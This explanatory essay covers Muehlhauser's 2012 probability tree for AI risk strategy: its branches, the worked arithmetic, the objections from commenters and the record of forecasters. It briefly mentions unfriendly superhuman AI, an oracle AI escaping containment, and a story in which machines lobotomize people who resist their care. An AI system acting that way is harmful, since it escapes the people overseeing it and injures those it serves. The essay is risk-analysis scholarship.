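# Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 probability tree for AI strategy

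## The post, its author and the questions it was meant to answer

"AI Risk & Opportunity: Strategic Analysis Via Probability Tree" is a short post that Luke Muehlhauser published on the group blog LessWrong on 7 April 2012. Muehlhauser was then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit concerned with the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence. In the post he proposes to study those dangers with a probability tree, a branching diagram of possible events with a probability on each branch. His starter tree splits the future into five candidates for the first transformative event and gives each an illustrative probability. He then sketches how the tree could grow to hundreds or thousands of branching points, until software could show which present actions would most raise the chance of a good outcome. He did not build that larger tree in the series the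 post belongs to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. LessWrong grew out of essays Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009 to help readers avoid common reasoning errors and, he hoped, think better about AI. Muehlhauser went from research fellow to director in 2011, and the institute published its first strategic plan under him. In March 2012 he counted only one other major research institute that worked mainly on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. So he was writing for a small group that had little money and had not agreed on how to spend it.

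This circle worried about an "intelligence explosion", an idea the statistician I. J. Good described in 1959 and named in 1965. Once a machine is better than people at designing machines, it can design a better one, which can design a better one still, and human ability soon falls far behind. Good saw that this could end in utopia or in extermination, and he thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Muehlhauser has written that reading Good's paragraph on the subject changed everything for him. His *AI Risk & Opportunity: A Timeline of Early Ideas and Arguments* (2012) traces the worry about machine successors back to Samuel Butler in 1863.

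Three terms from this circle recur throughout the post. Friendly AI (FAI) is a superhuman AI whose goals are good for humanity. In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe the task as encoding human, "or at least humane", values into the machine's utility function, the rule by which it ranks outcomes, and call this challenging but perhaps possible. Unfriendly AI (uFAI) is a superhuman AI without such goals. It need not be hostile. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, which Muehlhauser includes in his timeline, machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm lobotomize those who resist their care. Whole brain emulation (WBE), or "uploading", means running a detailed software copy of a particular human brain. An emulation would start out with a person's values, which made the approach attractive to some who doubted that anyone could write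 good values into a machine from scratch.

### The series

The post is the fifth instalment of a series. In the introduction, *AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis* (2012), Muehlhauser addresses readers who already accept that AI could bring either extinction or something close to utopia, and asks what they should do about it. He borrows the wording from Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent contributor to LessWrong: "In what direction should we nudge the future" to get the best chance of a good intelligence explosion? The nudges he had in mind included raising awareness of the dangers, forming a team to build Friendly AI and studying ways to confine an advanced AI. The instalments appeared in this order:

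1. The introduction, online by 6 March 2012.
2. "Humanity's Efforts So Far", a history of concern about AI, 21 March 2012.
3. "A Timeline of Early Ideas and Arguments", 31 March 2012.
4. "Questions We Want Answered", 1 April 2012.
5. "Strategic Analysis Via Probability Tree", 7 April 2012.
6. "Intelligence Amplification and Friendly AI", on making people smarter, 27 September 2013.

Almost eighteen months separate the last two, and the table of contents ends after the sixth with an ellipsis.

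The tree was the first instalment to attempt any strategic analysis. Muehlhauser had deliberately kept strategic questions out of the history, and Wei Dai complained in the comments on the timeline that knowing who first had which idea did little to help decide what to do now. Muehlhauser replied that his assistants had done most of the work and that the history could help people judge how often thinkers reach the same conclusions independently. He also admitted that he had hoped to find a good idea that was new to him, but had found none.

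*AI Risk and Opportunity* argues that people have to predict beforehand how an intelligence explosion will go and what they can change, because nobody can "try" several and keep the one that works best. This is hard to dispute for the event as a whole, but readers disagreed in the comments about how much could be tested on the way there. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, favoured steering dangerous projects towards "oracle" AI, a system that only answers questions, partly because people could run experiments with one. He wrote that the plan to build a Friendly AI directly depended on getting the theory right with no opportunity to test it. Wei Dai replied that once the knowledge of how to build oracles spread, somebody would fail to contain one or would turn one into a system that acts on its own initiative.

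Two months after publishing the tree, in *Strategic research on AI risk* (2012), Muehlhauser cited Norman Rasmussen's study of nuclear power plants as a precedent for this kind of forecasting. The study, which predates the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, correctly predicted several details of that accident that earlier experts had missed. The example suits the probability tree well because Rasmussen's team used event trees, which are closely related. But the team also had failure records for pumps, valves and other parts, and no such records exist for superhuman AI.

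### Twenty-five questions in no order

The introduction contains 25 sample questions, 13 that Muehlhauser had discussed in 2011 and 12 from a workshop held after that year's Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. The fourth instalment, *AI Risk & Opportunity: Questions We Want Answered* (2012), also has 25. Muehlhauser had dropped three (one asked whether Friendly AI research could take place on a seastead, a floating settlement) and added three, two of them from Wei Dai. Both lists include these:

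- how to reduce the risk of an arms race in AI;
- which kinds of "differential technological development" to encourage, that is, which technologies to speed up relative to others so that the protective ones come first;
- which interventions to put first;
- how people who worry about AI should deal with governments and corporations;
- whether there is a safe way to do uploads, so that the work does not turn into "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows the brain's mechanisms without copying any person;
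- how hard the "takeoff" would be, meaning how abruptly machine abilities would climb past human ones.

The list was "in no particular order", and Muehlhauser asked readers to pick out the three to five questions that were low-hanging fruit for discussion on LessWrong. This selects questions by how easy they are to make progress on, rather than by how much would change if somebody answered them.

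The questions also can't be answered separately. Under differential development, for instance, Muehlhauser asks whether to "push" on brain emulation. If Friendly AI is very difficult, emulated researchers might be very valuable, because they could perhaps finish the work before anyone builds unfriendly AI. If brain research mostly feeds neuromorphic AI, funding it brings unfriendly AI closer. The answer therefore depends on at least three other questions: how hard Friendly AI is, how strongly neuroscience feeds into AI, and whether safe uploading is possible. An arms race would also change the answer, because it would leave less time to develop emulation and Friendly AI.

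A donor choosing between brain emulation and work on arms races therefore needs a common measure to compare them. The measure Muehlhauser names in *AI Risk and Opportunity* is the expected value of an intervention, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that intervention. In the simplest case, a good outcome counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, so the expected value is the probability of a good outcome. A probability tree is a way to calculate that number when many uncertain events lie between the action and the result.

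### How a probability tree works

A commuter wants to know how likely she is to be late tomorrow. The chance of rain is 0.3. Her bus is late half the time when it rains and one time in ten when it stays dry. The last two figures are conditional probabilities, each the probability of one event given that another has happened. The first is written P(late | rain) = 0.5, where the vertical bar means "given".

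To draw the tree, she starts with a point where the weather is uncertain and gives it two branches, rain and dry. Each of these leads to a second point, where the uncertainty is about the bus. Such points are chance nodes. The probabilities on the branches leaving any one chance node must sum to 1, because exactly one of those branches will come true. The end of each path is a terminal node. To find the probability of arriving there, she multiplies along the path:

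P(rain and late) = P(rain) × P(late | rain) = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

| Path | Multiplication | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, bus late | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Rain, bus on time | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Dry, bus late | 0.7 × 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Dry, bus on time | 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.63 |

The probabilities of the four paths sum to 1. She is late on two of them, so her chance of being late is 0.15 + 0.07, or 22%.

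A terminal node can also carry a utility, a number for how good that ending is. Suppose she gives 1 to being on time and 0 to being late, so her expected utility is now 0.78. Taking a taxi on rainy days would cut P(late | rain) to 0.1 and her overall chance of being late to 10%. Taking an earlier bus every day would cut the two conditional probabilities to 0.3 and 0.05, making her overall chance of being late 12.5%. If she ignores the fare, the taxi is slightly better, with an expected utility of 0.90 against 0.875. Expected utility lets her compare the two options even though they act on different branches, and Muehlhauser wanted to make the same kind of comparison for brain emulation and arms races.

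A diagram that includes her choice of transport is strictly a decision tree, which adds points where somebody chooses. *Decision Trees*, a teaching chapter on the method, lists what makes such decisions confusing: nobody can predict the consequences with certainty, many factors matter at once, it may be worth gathering more information first, and people differ in their attitude to risk. AI strategy has all of these difficulties, and the series was itself an attempt to gather information before acting.

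Readers of the introduction were already arguing in conditional probabilities, without drawing a diagram. Armstrong wrote there that he expected less gain from pursuing Friendly AI than from other methods, which were "less likely to work, but more likely to be implementable". Vladimir Nesov, another regular on the site, could not see how a project with a lower chance of working could have the higher expected value. They meant different things by "work". Armstrong was separating the chance of completing a project from the chance that it turns out well once completed. To use invented numbers, if a Friendly AI project has a 5% chance of completion and a 90% chance of a good result after that, the product is 4.5%. An oracle project with 40% and 20% comes to 8%, so Armstrong's preference makes sense. If the oracle's second figure is only 10%, its product falls to 4% and the Friendly AI project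 comes out ahead. These two steps are enough to show which number they disagreed about, but a proper tree would need more branches. A failed oracle might leave the world worse off than no project, and Nesov also feared that safety guidelines for oracles would make it harder to argue against building advanced AI.

Armstrong also reported a longer chain of estimates in the comments on *AI Risk and Opportunity*. He said his colleagues at Oxford had assigned probabilities between 20% and 80% to a series of statements, including that AI is possible this century, that an intelligence explosion follows if so, and that doom follows from the explosion. He thought these multiplied to somewhere between 10% and 20%, though he could no longer find the figures. Such a chain is one path through a probability tree. But he saw little useful data on how hard a takeoff would be, and for that question he recommended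 scenario planning over probability estimates.

### What Muehlhauser asked of his readers

In the tree post, Muehlhauser's only request is for anonymous feedback on the series, in a notice that also appears on the three previous instalments. Only he will read the feedback, which he may use to improve past and future posts. He does not ask anyone for probability estimates, and the numbers on the branches are his own illustrations. Six days earlier, in *Questions We Want Answered*, he had invited readers to suggest further questions and to pick the easy ones. In question 24 on that list, Wei Dai asked, among other things, whether there was a better way to combine probability estimates from several people. Muehlhauser does not take up that question in the tree post.

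## How the tree works, from five first events to thousands of nodes

Muehlhauser chose a simple probability tree, citing an undergraduate mathematics textbook for the technique. He grants that morphological analysis, which lists the possible states of every factor in a problem and rules out the combinations that cannot occur together, could model the situation in more detail.

His tree starts from a chance node with five branches, one for each transformative event that might come first. He assumes that exactly one of the five will come first.

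| First event | What the branch covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| FAI | A superhuman AI with goals that are good for humanity | 0.01 |
| uFAI | A superhuman AI without such goals | 0.52 |
| WBE | A working software copy of a human brain | 0.07 |
| Doom | Human extinction from some other cause | 0.35 |
| Other | Everything else | 0.05 |

These figures are there "for the purposes of illustration". They are not forecasts, and Muehlhauser gives no evidence for any of them.

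The rule that only one event can be first mostly determines the borders between the branches. A future in which people build an unfriendly AI that kills everyone belongs under uFAI, so Doom must cover events like a war or pandemic that ends humanity before anyone builds a superhuman AI or an emulation. Other must cover whatever remains, such as a lasting world dictatorship that forbids all of this technology.

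Order matters in a tree like this. A University of Warwick handout on tree diagrams gives the example of two basketball free throws, where scoring and then missing is a different outcome from missing and then scoring. Likewise, a complete tree of AI futures would have separate paths for emulation followed by Friendly AI and Friendly AI followed by emulation.

So far, only the Doom branch has a utility, ending in a terminal node with utility 0. The branches for the other events, even uFAI, don't have endpoints yet. Until somebody adds more branches and utilities, nobody can use the tree to calculate expected utility or rank any two actions.

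### Extending it downstream and upstream

Muehlhauser proposes extending the tree in both directions from the first event. He would add branches for what happens next. After emulation, for example, one node might cover whether the people who control the first emulations care about safety, and another whether emulated researchers work out Friendly AI before anyone builds unfriendly AI. Each path then needs an "endgame scenario" and a utility for that scenario.

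He warns that beliefs about multiverses and simulations may complicate those utilities. For instance, someone who thinks countless other universes contain flourishing civilisations may regard extinction in this one as a smaller loss. Putting Doom at 0 also creates a more ordinary problem. A commenter on *AI Risk and Opportunity* listed "Lifeless universe", "Failed Utopia" and "Eternal Torture" among the possible endings of AI projects, and anyone who takes the last seriously needs utilities below zero.

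Upstream, Muehlhauser would put a series of earlier uncertainties in front of the five-way split. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI arms race has a probability of 0.6, and that Friendly AI comes first with probability 0.005 in a race and 0.0175 without one. The single figure for FAI is then a sum over two paths:

P(FAI first) = 0.6 × 0.005 + 0.4 × 0.0175 = 0.01

The total is the same as in the starter tree, but it is now split into parts that somebody might change. Cutting the chance of a race to 0.5 would raise P(FAI first) to 0.01125. Upstream nodes are useful mainly for showing the effects of such changes, since almost everything people can do now happens before the first event.

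### The private push

A third extension compares the outcomes with and without some shorter-term achievement. Muehlhauser's example is a "private push", in which a non-state actor passionate about safety invests $30 billion or more in brain emulation by 2042. He writes that there is perhaps a small chance that this actor would reach emulation before any state, upload Friendly AI researchers and have them finish their work before uFAI arrives.

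*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a later dialogue on a similar proposal, describes the appeal of the idea: AI safety researchers would not have to become more productive, because their emulations could be run faster. Muehlhauser does not explain why he chose $30 billion, but the job is large. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a human brain has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, and each synapse takes on the order of 100 bits to specify, or roughly two petabytes for the synapses alone. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* expects that emulations of fruit flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, but that mice and humans would require "an enormous investment".

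Muehlhauser labelled the branches in this part of the tree "X | private push" and "X | no private push". A commenter noticed that the numbers were wrong, because the probabilities given a push should sum to 1, and the probabilities given no push should separately sum to 1. The commenter suggested either changing them all to joint probabilities (the probability that a push happens and the outcome follows) or giving the push itself a probability and then drawing FAI, uFAI and Other under both push and no push. Another reader also wanted the push to have its own nodes.

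Both repairs give a valid tree. Invented numbers show why the version with separate nodes is easier to use. Let the push have a probability of 0.02:

| Outcome | Given a push | Given no push | Push and outcome | No push and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAI | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.0294 |
| uFAI | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.014 | 0.7546 |
| Other | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.1960 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

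The two joint columns add up to 1, as they should. In them, the probability of Friendly AI is 0.002 with a push and 0.0294 without one, but the first figure is lower only because pushes are rare, not because they do harm. A donor needs to compare the probability of Friendly AI if there is a push, 0.10, with the probability if there isn't, 0.03.

Even those two figures can mislead, because observing a $30 billion push for brain emulation is different from causing one. Someone would probably spend that much only if scanners and computers had already made emulation look feasible, and in that case emulation may well come first with or without the money.

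The error can be large. Suppose that emulation looks feasible in 20% of possible worlds, where it comes first with probability 0.25, and unpromising in the other 80%, where it comes first with probability 0.025. The average is 0.07, as in the starter tree. Now suppose that pushes happen only in the feasible worlds and have no effect. P(WBE first | push) is then 0.25, more than three times the average. The error can be fixed by placing feasibility before the push in the tree and comparing equally feasible worlds with and without a push.

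The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for this. He writes P(outcome | do(action)) for the probability of an outcome when somebody brings the action about, as opposed to merely learning that it occurred. A commenter on *AI Risk and Opportunity* used it to spell out Stuart Armstrong's preference for oracle projects, and added that a person can't simply decide to "complete FAI". The relevant probability is that of completion given the steps available. The Singularity Institute couldn't simply choose the private push either, because it did not have $30 billion and could at most have tried to persuade somebody who did.

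### A worked example

Muehlhauser wanted software to "test for how much the outcomes change when particular inputs are changed". This is called sensitivity analysis, and a tree small enough to calculate by hand can show how it works. In the example that follows, the five probabilities for the first event come from Muehlhauser, and all the other numbers are made up.

Let a good outcome be certain after FAI, have probability q after WBE and 0.1 after Other, and be impossible after uFAI or Doom. Zero for uFAI is harsh, but it fits the view in LessWrong Wiki's *Unfriendly artificial intelligence* that almost any powerful AI would be lethal unless people had explicitly programmed it to be benevolent. The overall chance of a good outcome is then:

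P(good) = 0.01 × 1 + 0.07 × q + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.015 + 0.07q

With q = 0.2, the total is 0.029. If a private push moves 0.07 of probability from uFAI to WBE, emulation comes first with probability 0.14 and the total rises to 0.043, a gain of 0.014. For any q, the gain is 0.07q.

| q | P(good) without the push | P(good) with the push | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0185 | 0.022 | 0.0035 |
| 0.2 | 0.029 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
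| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.035 |

The gain varies tenfold across a range of q that reasonable people might defend. But the split between uFAI and Doom, which together hold 0.87 of the probability, has no effect on the baseline because both score 0. Lowering Doom's 0.35 would change the baseline only if some of that probability moved to one of the other three branches.

Whether the uncertainty about q matters to a donor depends on what else they could fund. Suppose another project would move 0.01 of probability from uFAI to FAI, for a gain of 0.01. The push is better only if 0.07q exceeds 0.01, so q must be above 1/7, or about 0.14. The range in the table includes values above and below that threshold.

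A donor can also calculate how much it would help to learn q before choosing what to fund. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35, for an average of 0.2. A donor who has to choose now should fund the push, for an expected gain of 0.014. A donor who could learn q first would fund the rival if q is 0.05 (a gain of 0.01) and the push if q is 0.35 (a gain of 0.0245), for an average gain of 0.01725. The difference, 0.00325, is the value of information about q, and it would justify a fair amount of research on what happens after the first emulation.

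But none of this arithmetic gives a value for q. Sensitivity analysis can identify the input that deserves study, but that study has to happen outside the tree. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) lets readers run this sort of test on probabilities they set themselves, so they also have to study the inputs separately.

Changing one input at a time also doesn't expose a mistake in the layout. The example rests on two disputable assumptions: that a push moves probability from uFAI to WBE, and that q doesn't change when it does.

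*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* disputes the direction of the transfer. It argues that nobody can reach a whole emulation without first producing partial ones, which would give dangerous capabilities to people who build AI. If a push moved 0.03 from WBE to uFAI and another 0.005 from FAI to uFAI, the chance of a good outcome with q = 0.2 would fall from 0.029 to 0.018. The tree can represent this possibility only after someone has thought of it.

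The assumption about q is shakier still, because Muehlhauser's scenario rests on the idea that a safety-minded actor would use emulation better than a state would. If the push doubled q to 0.4 and left the probability of WBE at 0.07, the total would be 0.043, the same as if it had doubled only the probability of WBE. But an early arrival could lower q. In the comments on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, Armstrong recommended pushing for emulation, with scanning first and an emphasis on fully uploading actual people. Another commenter thought fast emulations were the most plausible alternative to having ordinary humans build Friendly AI, but opposed pushing for them now because it would be better for emulation to come late, when a shortage of computing power would no longer hold it back. If an early arrival halved q to 0.1 while the push doubled the probability of WBE, the total would still be 0.029,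 so the $30 billion would not have raised it.

If a Singularity Institute campaign could raise the chance of a push by one percentage point, it would add only 0.00014 to the chance of a good outcome, even with the favourable gain of 0.014. That is a hundredth of the gain from the push itself, though it might still be a good use of a small budget, given what is at stake.

### Why a large tree becomes unmanageable

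Muehlhauser imagined adding "hundreds or thousands of nodes", which would not add much detail. If every question has a yes-or-no answer and the tree asks every question on every path, each new question roughly doubles the number of chance nodes. Ten questions need 1,023 chance nodes and twenty need 1,048,575, and someone has to supply a probability for each node. His list of strategic questions had 25 entries, and 25 yes-or-no questions would need more than 33 million nodes.

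A sensible tree is smaller because some branches stop early, such as Doom, after which there are no AI policy questions left to settle. Still, a tree with a few thousand nodes has to leave most questions out of most branches, and the person drawing it has to decide which questions to omit before seeing how much they matter.

Muehlhauser knew that decision trees become "enormously large and complex very quickly", and wrote that with more resources he would probably use influence diagrams. An influence diagram shows each variable once, even if a tree would repeat it on many paths, and arrows run to it from the variables that directly affect it (its "parents"). The diagram also includes decisions and utilities. The private push would be a decision, with an arrow to the first event and perhaps another to whatever determines q.

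*Graphical Models in a Nutshell* uses a medical example to show how to count the numbers such a graph needs. A disease with no parents in the graph needs one number, the probability that the patient has it. Every other yes-or-no variable needs one probability for each combination of its parents' values. Three parents have eight combinations, so 20 variables with no more than three parents each need at most 20 × 8 = 160 numbers. (The true maximum is 143, because the arrows may not form a loop, so the earliest variables cannot have three parents.) A group of experts could discuss 160 numbers in a few days but could never discuss a million.

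The saving comes from assumptions about independence. A modeller who draws no arrow from "arms race" to "safe uploading is possible" is assuming that a race does not directly affect whether uploading is safe. This is often reasonable. When it is wrong, the software still calculates a precise answer, and the error is easy to overlook because it is a missing arrow.

As examples, Muehlhauser pointed to Analytica, a commercial program for building influence diagrams, and ICAM, the Integrated Climate Assessment Model, which researchers built with it. Analytica also allows numerical variables linked by formulas. A model of the private push could therefore treat spending as a dollar amount, whereas the tree counts $29 billion as no push at all.

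One of the readers who wanted separate nodes for the push also suggested turning the tree into a graph, to avoid repeatedly duplicating the terminal nodes. Someone objected that this would make it much harder to get the numbers from people, who would have to specify "clique potentials", whereas a tree needs only conditional probabilities. Calculations over the whole model would also get harder.

The University of Oxford's *Junction Trees and Message Passing* explains that a potential is a function of only a few variables, and that multiplying the potentials together gives the distribution over all the variables. A single potential need not be a probability of anything, so it is awkward to ask an expert about one. This difficulty applies to graphs whose links have no direction. The first reader replied that conditional probabilities still work if the graph is directed and has no loops, and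 that people who planned to use software for the tree might as well use it for the graph.

The reply is right about eliciting numbers, and an influence diagram is a directed graph. The objection about calculation is stronger. On a tree, anyone can find the probability of an outcome by adding up the paths that end there, whereas a graph needs an algorithm to combine its pieces in an efficient order. In an example from the University of Oxford notes with eight yes-or-no variables, the naive calculation takes 1,504 operations and one that follows the structure of the graph takes 240. This advantage grows with the number of variables. The tree's procedure is simpler, but a tree with 20 such variables has about a million paths.

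## Objections to the categories and to the invented numbers

Muehlhauser called the larger tree "much too large a project for me to undertake now". He also worried, though he wasn't sure, that putting "so many made-up probabilities" into a tree would not help much. The current post contains neither remark, but readers quoted both in the comments, and Muehlhauser quoted the second later that year. The post still includes a warning that a model can be internally consistent but disconnected from the real world.

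One reader was excited by the approach and sorry that Muehlhauser would not pursue it. Another complained that he explained how to use decision trees but not how to assign probabilities to the nodes. The complaint is fair, because software will multiply whatever numbers a user enters, and the post gives no procedure for finding good ones.

### Wei Dai's objection and the end of the series

Later in 2012 Wei Dai asked on LessWrong why the site and the Singularity Institute had not produced any good strategists. He had heard that people inside the institute had written a lot about strategy but nothing publishable, and that others had tried to organise the material and failed. Muehlhauser agreed that the work was "bogged down" but expected this to change.

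His own series had stalled because he had other priorities, and because further instalments would be a lot of work until there were clear write-ups of the standard material. Two of the institute's most knowledgeable strategists had also become unavailable. He hoped that continuing would be easier once the institute had built a wiki on AI risk. He was also waiting for Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, which he expected in 2013 but which came out in 2014. The series got only one more instalment, on making people smarter.

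Dai then asked what method would turn this material into recommendations. He saw no way to weigh the many strategic considerations against each other except by intuition, which he thought especially unreliable on this subject. Muehlhauser replied that people could put the known arguments into a quantitative framework, but he repeated his worry about made-up probabilities. He thought the field was still in the qualitative stage that normally precedes quantitative analysis.

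Dai doubted that the next stage would come in time. He asked how confident a small team working in secret on a Friendly AI could reasonably be that its design was correct. There must be an upper limit, and it matters to anyone choosing a strategy, but Dai had no idea how to derive it other than to "make it up". He thought deriving it could easily take a team several years. Muehlhauser answered that the recommendations would not be final, and that many would favour projects that also produce information, such as how hard Friendly AI really is. That is a sensible way to choose the next project, because it takes the value of information into account, but it doesn't give the tree the number Dai asked for.

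Dai's example also shows a problem with the FAI branch, which covers only AIs whose goals really are good. In his 2012 critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky imagines that the institute has a formal argument that its AI is friendly, checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people. Karnofsky, who was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, still put the chance of a bad outcome above 90%. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this and was relying mainly on the intuition that complex plans usually fail without feedback.

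Suppose he is right, and there is a 0.1 chance that the first team to switch on an AI believes it is friendly. Then more than 0.09 of that 0.1 belongs under uFAI and less than 0.01 under FAI. Anyone who reads the FAI branch as "a safety-minded team finishes first" will assign it at least ten times too much probability.

### Do unknown filters rule out every estimate?

A commenter on the tree post doubted that anyone could estimate the probabilities of these branches. The categories don't match kinds of technical effort, since an attempt at Friendly AI may produce an unfriendly one, and ordinary AI research may produce a friendly one by accident. Each category also contains a huge number of possible designs, and nobody can add up their probabilities.

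A design also has to pass through filters before it matters. It must run without crashing and be able to keep improving itself over an enormous range. The commenter pointed out that random code mostly crashes, and that the rest mostly does one or two very simple things. The goals that get through the filters could be just as unrepresentative of all possible goals. The commenter concluded that no generic argument about what AIs will want can work, because the filters depend on the AI's architecture.

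The filters can greatly change the chance that the first AI built has good goals, as invented numbers illustrate. Suppose one in a thousand possible designs has good goals. If developers were equally likely to build any of them, the chance would be 0.001. It rises to about one half if designs with good goals pass the filters a thousand times as often as the rest, and falls to about 0.00001 if they pass a hundredth as often. A count of possible designs therefore cannot support the view that nearly any powerful AI would be lethal unless somebody had explicitly made it benevolent, or the opposite view.

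But the argument works only against estimates that rest on such a count and against claims to precision. The commenter complained that nobody could guess these probabilities without knowing how people would implement the AI. In 2026 people know a good deal about that. Developers train large neural networks on human writing and then adjust their behaviour with human ratings. Researchers can study the resulting behaviour, although very different systems may replace these later.

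A rough estimate can also be enough for a decision. In the worked example above, the donor should prefer the private push if q, the chance of a good outcome after emulation, exceeds 1/7. A donor who can only place q between 0.3 and 0.9 can still choose easily, because the whole range is above 1/7. If the range is 0.01 to 0.9, the estimate doesn't settle the choice, and a single figure like 0.2 would hide that.

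### Why nuclear engineers could do it

The reactor study that Muehlhauser praised in June 2012 avoided this problem. One commenter credited its success to analysis of components and records of their failures, so nobody had to guess the overall chance of an accident.

Even so, failure records for single parts are not enough. Suppose a pump fails one time in 100 when it is needed. Two such pumps would fail together one time in 10,000 if their failures were independent. If a flood also disables both one time in 1,000, the true rate is about eleven times as high, but the analyst has to think of floods to include them. Reactor analysts therefore rely on judgement for some of the numbers and much of the layout, while Muehlhauser would have had to rely on it for nearly everything in the AI tree.

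In the exchange with Dai, he did suggest that data might help, in the form of economic models of past jumps in "optimization power" and a database of how the performance of technologies has improved over time. The database might help predict when AI and brain emulation would arrive. Such data could inform estimates of the first event's timing, but it is hard to see how they could show whether emulated researchers would solve Friendly AI.

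### The multiple-stage fallacy

The private push needs at least four successes in a row, from the appearance of an investor to the completion of Friendly AI in time. If four steps each have a probability of 0.5, the product is about 0.06. Splitting each step in two and giving each half a probability of 0.5 lowers the product to about 0.004, although nothing about the world has changed.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his account and disputes part of it. According to Yudkowsky, people multiply absolute probabilities where they need conditional ones, and even those who know better don't revise their beliefs enough when they merely imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded. He adds that people forget there may be other routes to the same result, and that they prefer middling probabilities, so a motivated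 sceptic can push the probability of any outcome towards zero by listing more stages. One of his examples is the forecaster Nate Silver's list of six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination could fail. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages without imagining what he would think of Trump after watching him win the earlier ones.

The other example was Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and said so in a footnote. He had also considered physical revival as another route and put its chance below 0.1%. He denied being a motivated sceptic, saying he had chosen a threshold in advance and would have signed up if the result had exceeded it. He conceded that his first version had so many "other" categories that they added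 up to a 75% chance of failure. He also agreed that it is really hard to imagine having seen the earlier stages happen, and said this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

His best evidence for the method is that businesses use it to predict how many people will complete a sequence of steps, and their predictions are much better than when they guess the total directly. But a business can usually measure how many people complete each step and correct its figures. The example supports breaking a problem into stages when there is feedback on the stages, as there was for reactor parts.

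A full tree is safer than a single chain in one respect, because the branches at every node must sum to 1, so a forgotten route is at least counted under Other. But a tree doesn't prevent people from failing to revise their beliefs to fit the earlier branches. One example is the chance that emulated researchers solve Friendly AI in time, given that emulation came first. If emulation came first, AI has probably advanced more slowly than people expected, so the researchers may have longer than today's forecasts suggest. Someone who estimates this probability while assuming the ordinary pace of AI will make it too low.

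The error makes the outcome at the end of the chain look too unlikely. Here that outcome is a rescue. Critics later made the same charge against Joe Carlsmith's estimate of AI catastrophe, where the outcome is a disaster. But a small product doesn't prove that anyone has committed the fallacy, since some outcomes do need many things to happen.

### How well forecasters have done

Muehlhauser could have asked other people for probabilities instead of making them up, but he might have received several incompatible sets. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, collects some evidence for doubting such estimates. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI experts, who gave very different answers to many questions, so few of them can have been close to the truth. The answers also changed with the wording of the question. Trained forecasters usually begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar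 events in the past, but superhuman AI has never been built, so there are no past cases to count. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress at the forecasting site Metaculus, the site's predictions only narrowly beat chance, although they did better in another analysis, which covered different AI questions.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together domain experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, and gave them incentives to persuade each other. After months of debate and millions of words, the two groups had not converged, and the experts still gave much higher probabilities of extinction from AI than the superforecasters did. This suggests that more discussion would not have produced an agreed number for the uFAI branch, though it doesn't show which group was wrong.

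There is now some evidence on how well these groups forecast a related question, the speed of AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take between six and 18 months. Todd's own projections from March 2025, of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if the trend continued, also proved too slow.

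Other forecasters came much closer over a shorter period. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the 2025 score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. So people can forecast well-defined scores a year ahead reasonably well, though their forecasts tend to be too low.

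The tree's probabilities depend on which event comes first, so anyone who expects AI to progress more slowly than it does will put too much probability on emulation, on a catastrophe from some other cause and on the events under Other. Averaging many forecasters who share this error won't remove it. Knowing how fast AI will progress doesn't tell anyone whether an AI will have good goals, so the superforecasters' poor record on progress is a stronger reason to discount their view of when dangerous AI might arrive than their view of how likely it is to kill everyone.

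AI may now be able to supply many of the numbers. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, which would have made a tree with thousands of nodes impractical. But Alexander's first open problem is whether AI can make conditional forecasts, and nearly all the forecasts in a tree after the opening node are conditional. Such forecasts are also hard to check. For example, if superhuman AI comes before emulation, nobody will learn whether a forecast about what would happen if emulation came first was accurate.

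### The five categories in 2026

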